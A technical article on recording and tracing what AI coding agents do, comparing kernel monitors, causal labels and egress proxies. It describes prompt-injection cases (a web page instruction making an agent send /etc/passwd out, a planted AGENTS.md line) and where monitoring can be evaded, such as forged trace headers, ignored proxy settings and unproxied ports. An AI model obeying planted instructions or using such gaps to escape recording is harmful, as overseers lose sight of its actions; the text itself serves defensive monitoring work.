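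Recording from the kernel seems to slow agents down very little, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bühler and colleagues timed 12 combinations of model and task, each ten times with their monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference in any of them. In eight of the 12, the median time was lower with monitoring, which the tools can't have caused. Agents' run times vary so much (the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median) that ten runs could reveal only a large slowdown. Bühler and colleagues calculated that confirming differences of the size they saw would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

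### AgentSight

A process tree leads from the worker back to the harness, but a harness may run hundreds of commands in a session. Without a cgroup for each tool call, there has to be another way to establish which of the model's requests produced process 4212. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this entirely from outside the harness, without modifying it.

AgentSight collects two streams of events with eBPF. The "intent stream" contains the agent's prompts to its model and the model's responses. These travel encrypted, so AgentSight hooks `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the encryption library functions that handle the text just before encryption and just after decryption. The "action stream" comes from the kernel and covers new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel follows forks from the agent's process and discards events from any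 process that doesn't descend from it.

A separate program then matches actions to model responses, using three signals:

- **Process lineage:** the action comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the action falls within a short window after a response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

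Suppose the model's response with the command `python3 refresh.py` arrives at 14:06:02.000. Process 4212 starts 100 milliseconds later, descends from the harness and runs the same command, so all three signals agree. Only lineage connects the worker to the tool call, because it starts one second after the response, outside the window, and the name clean_rows.py appears in the earlier response that wrote the script but not in this one.

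After AgentSight assembles a trace, it sends the trace to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst and explain anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three jobs with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao and colleagues, who built the competing tool AgentLoupe, later ran AgentSight on three similar jobs with a newer Claude Code, five times each:

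| Job | Zheng and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s to 132.33 s (+3.4%) | 167.14 s to 174.70 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 22.54 s to 23.64 s (+4.9%) | 100.40 s to 102.90 s (+2.5%) |
| Compiling | 92.40 s to 92.72 s (+0.4%) | 23.00 s to 23.40 s (+1.7%) |

The AgentSight paper claims an overhead of less than 3%. The average was 2.9%, but two of the three jobs exceeded 3%. Agents vary so much between runs that three or five repetitions are too few to measure an effect of a few percent reliably, so the differences between the columns don't support any conclusion. Still, a rival with no motive to favor AgentSight also found an overhead below 5% on every job.

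The paper has three case studies. In the main one, an agent had to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction by reading `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page fetch to the upload, and merged them into 37, few enough for a person to read. The second model rated the trace as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

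The other two cases concern waste. In one, a research agent built with the crewAI toolkit kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model detected the loop. In the other, six Claude Code agents worked on one repository and produced 3,153 events even after merging. The trace showed them waiting for one another and retrying because of locked files.

These results show that the traces can be useful to a reader, but not how often AgentSight matches an action to the right response, because Zheng and colleagues did not compare the matches with a known correct answer. Three case studies cannot support their claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships."

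AgentSight has developed a good deal since the paper. In *AgentSight*, the documentation for version 1.0.29, the open-source group eunomia-bpf, which publishes the tool, describes a program that can record any command, save the session in a database and export the model calls as OpenTelemetry spans. The eBPF probes need root, but the agent still runs as an ordinary user. Without root, the live view falls back on lists of running processes and the session files that the agent writes about itself. An operator who relies on this fallback loses the reliable fork events and the independence from the agent that were the reason to use AgentSight.

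Reading the model traffic also takes more work than the paper suggests. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so a hook on the system's copy misses their traffic, and AgentSight has to find the functions inside each program. This doesn't work for the Cursor editor, so AgentSight reads Cursor's session files instead. The documentation repeats the figure of less than 3% but calls it CPU overhead, whereas the paper measured completion time.

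### Two tool calls at once

Many harnesses let a model request several tool calls in one response and run them in parallel. Suppose that one response asks for two refreshes, call A for European suppliers and call B for American ones:

```
15:30:00.000  response arrives with calls A and B
15:30:00.040  4100 → 5301   python3 refresh.py --region eu
15:30:00.045  4100 → 5302   python3 refresh.py --region us
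15:30:00.210  5301 → 5310   python3 clean_rows.py
15:30:00.215  5302 → 5311   python3 clean_rows.py
```

All four processes start within 215 milliseconds of the response, so a 500-millisecond window matches each of them to both call A and call B. A narrower window wouldn't help, because both calls came in the same response. The two workers also run the same command.

Here, lineage and arguments together show which call started each process. Process 5310 is a child of 5301, whose command contains `--region eu`, as does call A, so both processes belong to call A. If refresh.py took its region from a queue instead, both commands would be just `python3 refresh.py`. The process tree would still separate the processes into two families, but it wouldn't show which family belongs to which call. That is good enough for an engineer who only wants to identify the session. It isn't enough if call A came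 from the user's request and call B from a sentence planted on a web page, because the engineer then needs to know which call started each process.

The processes are even harder to match to calls if both calls go to a tool server that is already running, say as process 5200, and the server starts the workers itself. Then 5310 and 5311 have the same parent and command and start five milliseconds apart, so all three of AgentSight's signals fit both calls equally well.

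Wong and Chen's ExecWeave has an optional matcher that handles this by leaving ambiguous commands unlinked. For each command in the agent's log, it looks for compatible processes in the next three seconds, or until the tool call finishes if that is sooner, and draws a link only if it finds exactly one. Given two runs of `python3 refresh.py`, it finds two candidates for each call and links neither. In their controlled tests, the matcher made no link in ambiguous cases, as intended, while a variant that always chose the nearest process in time made false links.

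Abstaining helps only when the recorder has captured more than one candidate process. If it missed process 5301, the matcher would find only 5302 and could link call A to call B's process. Wong and Chen constructed this case and got the wrong link. A much simpler rule, matching on the program's path alone, did just as well on their tests, so there is little reason to expect more sophisticated matching to remove the problem.

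An identifier removes this ambiguity if the harness attaches it before the work begins. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing security failures from agents' traces, joins a tool call to its result only if both carry the same call ID, and it gives each retry a new ID. This matches each result to the right call even if two calls use the same tool or finish out of order. Giving each tool call its own cgroup does the same for processes. Process 5310 would be in call A's group and 5311 in call B's from the moment they started. With the tool server, the groups help only if the server puts each worker into the right group, because otherwise both workers inherit the server's group.

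### What process records miss

Agents can run code without starting a new process. Many have a Python interpreter that stays open for the whole session, as in a notebook, so that variables survive from one tool call to the next. If the agent had sent the text of refresh.py to such an interpreter, the script would have started without a fork or exec, and there would have been no process 4212. The worker would still appear, but as a child of an interpreter that had started that morning and had since run forty other pieces of code. Wong and Chen point out that sub-agents can share a process in the same way, so that several agents have the same process ID.

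An operator can have the harness start a fresh interpreter for each call, but variables are then lost between calls. Recording when each piece of code starts and ends is less disruptive, and it works as long as the interpreter runs one piece at a time and leaves nothing running in the background.

The page fetch creates no process either. To record it, the recorder has to watch network calls as well as forks, and it then logs that process 4212 connected to a certain address. According to Cui and colleagues, even a recorder that watches files and connections can miss files that a program maps into its memory and operations that go through io_uring, a Linux interface that lets programs queue work for the kernel without a separate system call for each item.

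Kernel-level records don't show what a connection was for. Whether refresh.py is fetching the supplier's page or ordering a cloud machine, they show only an encrypted connection from process 4212 to port 443 of some server. AgentSight can read text at the encryption library, but its hooks are set up to capture the agent's conversation with its model, and a script may use a different library.

Local actions can be just as hard to interpret. Bühler and colleagues planted five kinds of attack in the instructions that agents read, and the agents carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. Fixed rules applied to the system calls caught 14 of these. All four misses involved a script that added a hostile address to a project's Git settings, so that a later upload could send the code there. The system calls showed only a program writing to a file in its own workspace, which agents do routinely.

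The nightly script starts a process on the same machine, but the scheduler is that process's parent, so connecting the process to the session takes something like the file labels that Bao and colleagues use.

The cloud machine is even harder to trace to refresh.py, because it has its own kernel and process 1, so no fork links the two. The local record ends with process 4212 opening a connection to the cloud provider at 14:07, and the provider's log begins in the same minute with a request made with the data team's key. If other processes on the host were connected to the provider at the time, the process records can't show which connection carried the request.

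## Work that runs later or under a different parent

At 03:00 on the morning after the refresh, the nightly script runs for the first time. The standard Linux scheduler, cron, starts it, and the recorder on the host adds it to the process tree:

```
1  init
└─ 812  cron
   └─ 9107  nightly.sh     03:00:00
```

This tree is correct, because cron did start the script and the recorder missed nothing. A control group wouldn't link the script to the agent's session either, since the script starts in cron's group. If the agent has its own user account, the account shows that an agent scheduled the job, but not in which session. Every process from that session may have exited by the time the script runs.

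Process ancestry records which process forked which, while causal ancestry records whose action made the work happen. The two agree for the worker, because refresh.py both caused and started it. They differ for the nightly script. Its parent is cron, but it runs because process 4212 wrote nightly.sh and had a line added to cron's table of scheduled jobs. nightly.sh and cron's table are the only connection between the session and process 9107.

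### Containers and instruction files

The two kinds of ancestry can also differ when there is no delay. Suppose refresh.py runs its worker in a container with `docker run`. This command is only a client. It sends a request through a socket to Docker's background service, which starts the container. The process tree shows a short-lived client under refresh.py and, elsewhere, a container under the service.

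Desktop programs have long handed work to processes that were already running. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu describe an attack that began with a link in an email. When the user clicked the link, the email program started a new Firefox process, which only passed the link to a Firefox process that was already running. The older process then downloaded the malware.

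Instruction files are a harder case. Many harnesses load a file such as AGENTS.md into every new session. Suppose one session adds a line telling agents to take prices from a supplier's test server. A week later, a colleague starts a new session, which reads the line and fetches test prices. All the processes descend from the second session's harness, and that session made the requests, so its trace can be complete and still omit the first session, which caused the mistake.

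Some agents write their own standing instructions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a runtime that adds the agent's memory file to the system prompt of every new session. A background program also wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, with a prompt to carry out the tasks in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the agent wrote itself. The prompt is the same every time, so an engineer tracing a task's origin has to find out who wrote that line in the file.

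Timestamps are a poor substitute for that history. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) used file contents to trace work passed between 45 real coding-agent sessions, and linked 24 pairs of sessions. A rule based on a ten-minute gap found only six of these pairs, because 95.5% of the reuse happened more than ten minutes apart. The 24 pairs were inferred from file contents, so they can't be treated as a known correct answer. A longer window would find more of them, but it would also take in more unrelated sessions.

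A harness can avoid the gap for jobs it schedules itself. In *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime with its own scheduler, the agent creates jobs through tools, and each job later arrives as a message with its name, kind and tags. A developer could put the session ID in the tags. This doesn't help with refresh.py, which was scheduled directly in cron.

### How AgentLoupe carries a label to the nightly script

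A causal label is an identifier attached to a process, file or socket and passed on when another process uses it. AgentLoupe, the system by Bao and colleagues, uses these labels to connect delayed work to an agent's conversation with its model. It records model traffic and system calls much as AgentSight does, but it also keeps a table of labels in the kernel and updates it as the agent's processes use files and sockets.

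For the nightly script, it works as follows:

1. **A new prompt gets a new label.** The harness sends the user's request to the model. AgentLoupe recognizes a new, independent prompt by keywords in the message and gives the sending thread the next unused number, say 41.
2. **A child inherits its parent's label.** Process 4212 gets label 41 at the fork.
3. **A write labels the file.** When 4212 writes nightly.sh, AgentLoupe stores 41 under the file's inode, the kernel's own record of the file. An inode stays the same when somebody renames the file.
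4. **Opening or executing a file passes the label on.** At 03:00, process 9107 executes nightly.sh and gets 41 from it.
5. **Sockets carry labels too.** When a labeled process connects or sends a message, AgentLoupe stores the label with the socket. A process that receives a message from the socket gets the label.

The record of the night's work then looks like this:

```
14:06:02   fork      4100 → 4212          label 41
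14:07:10   write     4212 → nightly.sh    label 41
03:00:00   execute   nightly.sh → 9107    label 41
03:00:01   connect   9107 → supplier      label 41
```

An engineer who starts from the connection can find the prompt by looking up label 41. The lookup does not depend on cron's place in the process tree or on the thirteen-hour gap between the second and third lines.

The fifth rule should in principle cover the container as well. The Docker client would label its socket, the service would take the label when it received the request, and the container would inherit it. Bao and colleagues did not evaluate such a case.

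With only these five rules, separate sessions would soon end up with the same label. The harness of the colleague's session would get label 41 when it opened AGENTS.md and pass that label to everything it started. AgentLoupe keeps the sessions separate in the log by giving the colleague's prompt a new label, say 58, and writing a record that links 58 to 41.

A label also can't overwrite a newer label or one from another session. AgentLoupe logs each refused transfer, so a possible influence remains visible even though the label didn't move. Operators can also set labels to expire and specify items to ignore.

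### What the tests found

Bao and colleagues timed AgentLoupe on the same three jobs as AgentSight. The table shows the extra time compared with no monitoring, as the mean of five runs, with AgentSight's figures for comparison:

| Job | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
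| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Passing labels on accounts for most of the cost. Compiling paid the most relative to its length, probably because a compiler opens and writes so many files. (The −0.1% is random variation.)

Bao and colleagues also tried AgentLoupe on two planted attacks. In the first, the agent installed a scheduled job that later gave an attacker remote access. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and connected the user's request to the script, the scheduler's later run and the network connection. The entries cover five exchanges with the model, all in one chain with one label. The label seems to narrow the source only to those five, and an engineer would need the record of the file write to identify the right one.

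In the second test, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, and a later session carried it out when given an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries in two chains and linked them through the file. A language model then reviewed both traces and rated them as serious threats, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90. Since both tests were attacks by design, the ratings don't show how the reviewer would treat a harmless nightly job.

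Bao and colleagues say AgentSight would miss both connections, because the connections cross from one process tree to another and far exceed its time window. Given AgentSight's design, this is very likely true. But the researchers did not run the two tools side by side on these cases, and they list that comparison as future work.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with more repetitions, but its labels hold less information. A label marks a process or file only as connected to a monitored agent, without a prompt number. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read it. They ran this 30 times with each of two versions on each of two machines, and recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs. One read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Langfuse, an application-level tracing tool, recorded the agent's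 own steps but not the later read. They had scripted the chain in advance, so the result shows that their rules work as intended, but not how many chains the rules would catch in ordinary use.

A nightly schedule also involves a much longer delay than tens of seconds. Agent-Warden's file labels last only while the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory, so a reboot deletes them and a memory shortage can too. AgentLoupe also keeps its tables in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues describe no way of restoring them. If the machine restarts at midnight, cron will still run the script at 03:00, but the script's label will probably be gone. Cui and colleagues suggest storing labels in extended attributes, small pieces of metadata that the file system saves with a file, though this adds work to each update.

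### Dependency explosion

Suppose that refresh.py writes prices.csv, which gets label 41. Five programs open the file the next morning, and each of them writes four files of its own. That makes 20 more labeled files. If five further programs open each of those, and each again writes four files, the count grows like this:

| Round | Programs that get label 41 | Files they write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
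| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

If each file has *r* readers and each reader writes *w* files, round *n* adds (*r* × *w*)^*n* files. The numbers grow more slowly in real programs, which share many of their files. Still, once most of the machine has label 41, the label no longer helps anyone find what the session did, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

A single busy process can also spread a label to unrelated jobs. To find its new job, cron has to open the table that the agent changed. By AgentLoupe's fourth rule, cron then gets label 41, and by the second rule it passes the label to every job it starts, including an unrelated backup. Bao and colleagues don't mention a special rule for schedulers. An operator could perhaps set AgentLoupe to ignore cron, and nightly.sh would still get its label from the script file. But if the agent had put the whole command in cron's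 table and written no script, ignoring cron would remove the only link between the job and the agent.

AgentLoupe's stated protection against dependency explosion is to pass labels only through explicit handoffs such as forks, writes and opens. This can't be enough by itself, because every step in the table above is an explicit handoff. The guards and the fresh label for each prompt do more to limit the spread of labels, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains.

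### Earlier ways to limit the spread

Security researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) presented BackTracker, which starts from a suspicious file or process and works backward through logged system calls to find everything that could have affected it. King and Chen tested it on a machine they had left open to attackers. For one attack, a day's log contained 155,344 processes, files and other objects. BackTracker narrowed these to 5,281 that could have affected the altered file, and filters reduced them to 24.

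Some of the clutter came from `.bash_history`, where the bash shell saves past commands. Each shell reads the file when it starts and commonly writes to it when it exits, so every shell session depends on all the earlier ones. King and Chen point out that these are true dependencies. Hiding them makes the graph readable but may hide a link the attacker used.

Later systems captured whole-system provenance, a record of how information moved among all the processes, files, sockets and other objects on a machine from startup to shutdown. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents one such system, CamFlow, which followed PASS, Hi-Fi and LPM. CamFlow creates a new version of an object each time information flows into it, so a file that a program wrote at 14:00 isn't recorded as depending on something the same program read at 15:00.

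CamFlow's users can limit the record to what came from a chosen file, program or control group, and can stop tracking from spreading through certain kinds of object, such as directories. Pasquier and colleagues warn that a record with such limits is no longer guaranteed to be complete. CamFlow lets one object hold any number of labels, whereas AgentLoupe's guards control which label may replace another. If two sessions edit the same file, AgentLoupe may therefore show one of them only in the log of refused transfers.

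AgentLoupe thus spreads its labels in a mostly familiar way, but their starting point is new. Bao and colleagues argue that in whole-system provenance the trail ends at the agent's process, so a whole session becomes a single point on the graph. Because AgentLoupe reads the model traffic, it can start a separate trail at each prompt.

Starting fresh at each prompt resembles the remedy that Lee and colleagues proposed for long-running programs. In their Firefox example, the user had visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. The ordinary audit log linked Firefox to 225 network connections, any of which could have supplied the malware. Lee and colleagues split each program's run into units, one for each pass through the loop in which it handles a new request:

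| Graph of the attack | Processes | Files | Communication channels | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| After splitting into units | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

The smaller graph led to the right email. To produce that graph, Lee and colleagues had to analyze each program in training runs and then modify its executable file. An operator could do that once for cron or Docker's service, but hardly for every program an agent writes. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, divides activity more coarsely, by login session, which also reduces false links between machines.

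Another approach is to let labels weaken. In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar give each process and file an integrity score between 0 and 1, and treat anything below 0.5 as suspicious. A program that reads a file takes the lower of its own score and the file's. When a benign program writes to an existing file, the program's score is raised slightly for the comparison, and the file takes the lower of that raised score and its own.

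If this allowance is 0.2 and a suspicious file has a score of 0.1, a benign program that reads the file drops to 0.1, and a clean file it then writes to drops to 0.3. If a second benign program reads that file and writes to another clean one, the last file drops only to 0.5 and so doesn't count as suspicious. A benign program's own score also recovers over time, on the theory that bad input that takes over a program will do so soon. Programs that run suspicious code get neither the allowance nor the recovery. On data from two exercises with simulated attackers, Hossain and colleagues made their graphs 35 times smaller and, by their account, missed no significant attacker activity.

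Discounting what ordinary programs do with ordinary files is a good way to look for attackers but a doubtful way to trace lineage. A harmless nightly job would be discounted too, even though the engineer still needs to know which session scheduled it.

In principle, a recorder could avoid most false links by following individual bytes through each program. Hossain and colleagues estimate that this takes between two and ten times the normal running time, and it also requires extensive changes to the programs. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concludes that finer data would address the cause of the problem, while existing algorithms only reduce it. *ProGQL* (2025) reports that provenance graphs often exceed a million edges, and *SherAgent* (2026) finds that current investigation tools still keep many irrelevant entries.

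### Whether a label settles the question

Bao and colleagues call the association between an event and its prompt "definitive" because the label is already on the event, so nobody has to infer the association afterwards. This is an advantage over matching by time. But AgentLoupe's rules determine which events get a label, and those rules can produce false links or miss true ones. Bao and colleagues state that they have not measured how often either happens.

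The rules can lead to both errors. A process gets a file's label when it opens the file, so a program that opens prices.csv and closes it without reading it gets a false link. A program that already has the file open when refresh.py writes to it, and reads the new rows later, appears to get no label. Agent-Warden waits for a successful read, which should avoid both errors, but it can't follow information through Unix sockets, which the Docker client normally uses to reach its service.

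Even a correct record of a read doesn't prove that the file changed what the reader did. In *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, Shafique, Po and Goel tested for such an effect on a server where an attacker had altered the password file. Two attacker sessions and two legitimate ones followed, and label-passing rules would have linked all four to the break-in. They replayed each session several times with the altered file to measure how much its system calls normally varied, then replayed it with the original file. They scored the differences so that a result above 1 meant more change than normal variation would explain. The attacker's sessions scored 7.87 and 1.99, and the legitimate ones 0.93 and 0.94. The method separated the sessions that depended on the change from those that had only read the file, though they tested a single scenario and did the replays by hand.

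Influence is harder to detect when it passes through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may rewrite or summarize what it reads, or use it only to decide what to do next. A line in AGENTS.md could lead the agent to choose one supplier over another even if none of the line's words appear in any command. Comparing texts would miss that influence, while a label would link the file to everything the session did afterwards, whether or not the line affected it.

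Replay can also help here. To detect planted instructions, *AgentSentry* (2026) reruns an agent's step without side effects, keeping or masking the user's request and keeping or cleaning the intermediate content. It can repeat each combination, since a model may answer differently each time. An engineer could adapt this by running the colleague's session several times with the line about the test server and several times without it. If the agent fetches test prices only when the line is present, the engineer has good evidence that the first session caused the mistake. The test needs a saved copy of everything else the model received, and small effects would take many runs to detect.

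Some links don't need such a test. King and Chen distinguish between affecting an object and controlling it, and the nightly script is close to control. Process 9107 ran the text that process 4212 had written, so if the label is correct, there is little doubt about what caused the work. For AGENTS.md, the label identifies an earlier session that may have influenced the agent. An operator should therefore record the kind of handoff along with the label, so that an engineer can tell an executed script from a file that a program only opened.

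## Adding lineage to network traffic with an egress proxy

Process records can show that refresh.py connected to some server, but not that it requested the supplier's price page.

An egress proxy is a server outside the sandbox that the sandbox's outgoing traffic must pass through. Because the proxy itself sends each request to its destination, it can log the full web address and add a trace header. It does the forwarding and reporting that refresh.py leaves out, so the script needs no tracing code.

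### Following the page fetch

refresh.py sends an ordinary request:

```
GET /prices HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32.3
```

The supplier receives the same request with one more line:

```
GET /prices HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32.3
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-7e0d41c9a2f85b36-01
```

In between, five things happen:

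1. **Routing.** The sandbox's network delivers the connection to the proxy, although refresh.py addressed it to the supplier.
2. **Identification.** The proxy works out which sandbox the connection came from, for example by its private network address.
3. **Decryption.** The proxy poses as the supplier's server, so that it can read the request.
4. **Adding context.** The proxy opens a span of its own, 7e0d41c9a2f85b36, under the span of the tool call that ran refresh.py. It writes the trace ID and its own span ID into the header.
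5. **Recording and forwarding.** The proxy logs the request, opens a second encrypted connection to the real supplier and sends the request there.

The third step works because an HTTPS client accepts a server that presents a certificate from a certificate authority (CA) on the client's list. The client's first message normally includes the server's name, unencrypted, in a field called SNI. The proxy reads this name, creates a certificate for supplier.example and signs it with its own CA. The operator has already put that CA on the sandbox's list, so refresh.py accepts the certificate and encrypts its request in a way the proxy can decrypt.

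Technically, this is a man-in-the-middle attack that an operator carries out on its own sandbox. The proxy handles passwords and tokens in plaintext, and anyone who obtains the CA's private key can impersonate any website to clients that trust the CA.

The entry in the proxy's log might look like this:

```
14:06:40.310   sandbox sb-19   session s-7f3a   call-12
               GET https://supplier.example/prices
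               span 7e0d41c9a2f85b36   parent c1d5e8a90b7f3624
```

### Proxy settings and forced routes

The usual way to direct a program to a proxy is to set the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Many HTTP libraries read them, but a program can ignore them, and a script that clears its worker's environment removes them. If the sandbox also has an ordinary route to the internet, a program that doesn't use them connects directly, and its request succeeds without appearing in the proxy's log.

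To prevent this, the operator has to remove every other route. Freestyle's *How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy*, a guide from a company that provides virtual machines for agents, describes two ways to do it with mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy:

- **Transparent mode.** The sandbox's default route leads to a machine that runs the proxy, and a firewall rule there redirects ports 80 and 443 into it. The guide's test removes all the proxy variables and runs `curl`, which still succeeds through the proxy.
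- **Regular mode.** Programs still need the proxy settings, but the sandbox has no default route and the firewall lets it reach only the proxy's port. A program that ignores the settings can't connect to anything outside.

*AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for vetting the actions of coding agents, enforces a similar rule on the system call that opens a connection. It allows only connections to the proxy and to the machine itself.

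In regular mode and under AgentBouncer's rule, a program's outbound connection either goes to the proxy or fails. Transparent mode guarantees this only for ports 80 and 443. Requests to other ports leave through the same machine but bypass the proxy, so they can succeed without being logged. Transparent mode is still more convenient for agent-written code because it works with whichever HTTP library the model chose.

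### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

In April 2026 the cloud company Cloudflare added outbound Workers to its sandboxes. A Worker is a small program that runs on Cloudflare's platform. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), a developer writes a JavaScript handler function, and the platform runs it on every web request from the sandbox. The handler runs outside the sandbox but on the same machine, and it can log, change or refuse the request.

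Cloudflare designed this mainly for credentials. A handler can add a secret token to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the code inside never holds the token. With this setup, refresh.py would not have found a cloud key.

The handler also receives `ctx.containerId`, an ID for the container that made the request. Cloudflare's example uses it to look up a different key for each sandbox, and a developer could also use it to look up a session.

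According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, each sandbox has its own temporary CA and private key, and the key stays in a helper process beside the sandbox. A leaked key would endanger only that sandbox. Sandboxes trust the CA by default, but for Cloudflare's plain containers, a developer has to turn on HTTPS interception and install the CA at startup.

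Cloudflare's documentation makes it possible to inject trace context but doesn't show how. Its examples add a header called `x-auth-token`, and none of them adds `traceparent`. A handler that did so could follow the same pattern:

```js
MySandbox.outbound = async (request, env, ctx) => {
  const call = await currentCall(env, ctx.containerId);
  const span = newSpanId();
  const traced = new Request(request);
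  traced.headers.set("traceparent", `00-${call.traceId}-${span}-01`);
  console.log(ctx.containerId, call.id, span, request.method, request.url);
  return fetch(traced);
};
```

This is a sketch, and the developer would have to write `currentCall` and `newSpanId`. The proxy logs each request before forwarding it, so it still has a record of requests that get no response.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system for agents, routes traffic more strictly. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes containers with networking turned off and virtual machines with no network device. Their traffic can leave only through a private channel to a supervisor, which runs the proxy outside the sandbox and blocks any connection that the operator's policy doesn't list.

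OpenShell can also tell which program opened a connection, which a container ID can't show. Its policy names the programs that may reach each destination, so the supervisor checks the executable that owns the connection and that executable's ancestors. In the format that NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes, the page fetch would produce two lines like these:

```
NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/python3(4212) -> supplier.example:443
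HTTP:GET [INFO] ALLOWED GET https://supplier.example/prices
```

An engineer can look up the process ID in the process records to find the tool call. But the process ID is on the first line and the web address is on the second, and in this short format only the server's name and the time connect the two lines. If two scripts fetch pages from the same supplier at once, the engineer can't tell which script fetched which page.

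NVIDIA built the check for access control, where the executable is what matters. The executable alone is of little use for lineage, because every Python script in the sandbox runs as `python3`. OpenShell can rewrite requests, but NVIDIA's two guides describe doing so for credentials and content filtering, not trace headers.

| | Cloudflare | NVIDIA | Freestyle, transparent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
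| Route to the proxy | Platform intercepts ports 80 and 443 | Only channel out of the sandbox | Default route, then a redirect of ports 80 and 443 |
| Source of a request | Container ID | Sandbox, executable and process ID | Private network address |
| CA | One per sandbox | One per sandbox | One for all sandboxes behind the proxy |

### Which parent the proxy can name

The hard part of the handler above is `currentCall`. A container ID or network address identifies a sandbox, so the proxy also needs a mapping from sandbox to session and another from session to tool call.

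The session is easy to identify if each session has its own sandbox, because the harness can record which session a sandbox belongs to when it creates the sandbox. Whether sessions have separate sandboxes depends on how the developer names them. One of Cloudflare's examples opens a sandbox called `agent-session`, while another uses the user's ID as the name, so all of a user's sessions would share a sandbox and its ID would identify only the user. Freestyle warns that a network address can later belong to another virtual machine, so the mapping must include the times at which each machine held the address.

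To identify the tool call behind a request, the proxy needs the harness to tell it when each call starts and ends. On Cloudflare, the harness could store the current call in the sandbox's Durable Object, a small program with its own storage. The handler can then query that object by container ID. The harness could also reinstall the handler before each call, with the call's span ID as a parameter.

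Either method works while the agent makes one call at a time and leaves nothing running. But refresh.py exits at 14:07:20 and its worker keeps running. Suppose the agent's next tool call, call-13, starts at 14:07:30, and the worker then downloads a table of exchange rates. The handler looks up the current call and wrongly attributes the download to call-13. The same error would occur even if the worker had opened its connection before 14:07:30, because Cloudflare applies a new handler to connections that are already open.

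A smaller error occurs at the switch if call-13 starts before the proxy has the new mapping, because its first requests then get call-12 as their parent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model in sandboxes, deals with the same timing problem for access rules. Its proxy can change a sandbox's rules between setup and the agent's first command, and the command that changes them returns only once the new rules are in force. A harness that switches parents likewise needs its update command to return only once the proxy has the new mapping.

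A better solution is to give each tool call its own proxy port. Linux firewall rules can match a connection by control group, so an operator could redirect traffic from call-12's group to one port and traffic from call-13's group to another. The worker stays in call-12's group, so its traffic keeps going to call-12's port. This requires control over the firewall on the machine where the code runs, which a customer of a hosted sandbox may not have.

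When the proxy can't establish which tool call led to a request, it should record the session and leave the tool call blank. For example, if cron runs the nightly script inside the sandbox and the sandbox still exists at 03:00, the proxy can identify the session from the sandbox that sent the page fetch, without any label on the script file. But no tool call is running at that hour, and the last one before it may have had nothing to do with the script.

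### Trace headers from the script

refresh.py might send a traceparent header of its own. If the model added tracing, the header is useful, because it names a span inside the script and so gives a more precise parent than the proxy can. If a planted instruction led the script to send a false header, the request could end up in another session's trace. The proxy needs a rule that covers both cases:

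| Rule | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the script's header | The script's own spans stay connected to the request | The script can place the request in any trace |
| Replace it | The parent always comes from the proxy | A genuine span in the script loses its link to the request |
| Keep it only if the trace ID belongs to the current tool call | Genuine spans stay connected | The script can still name the wrong span within its own trace |

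OBI, OpenTelemetry's eBPF-based instrumentation, keeps a trace header supplied by the application. However, Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advise services not to accept trace headers from clients outside their trust boundary, for instance by removing them at a firewall. A sandbox that runs agent-written code belongs outside that boundary, even if it is in the company's own data center.

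The third rule seems best, provided that the proxy also logs the parent it inferred independently. The script can then mislead an engineer only about its place within one trace, and the engineer can see the discrepancy in the log.

Under any of the rules, the proxy should set the "sampled" flag itself. W3C treats a caller's flags as recommendations, partly because a caller may abuse them, but it says services should respect the "sampled" flag. A script that sent 00 as its flags could therefore stop a service that follows this advice from recording its request.

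### What the log and the header each provide

The proxy's log shows that session s-7f3a fetched the price page at 14:06:40, even if the supplier ignores the traceparent header. Code in the sandbox can't alter the entry because the log is outside the sandbox.

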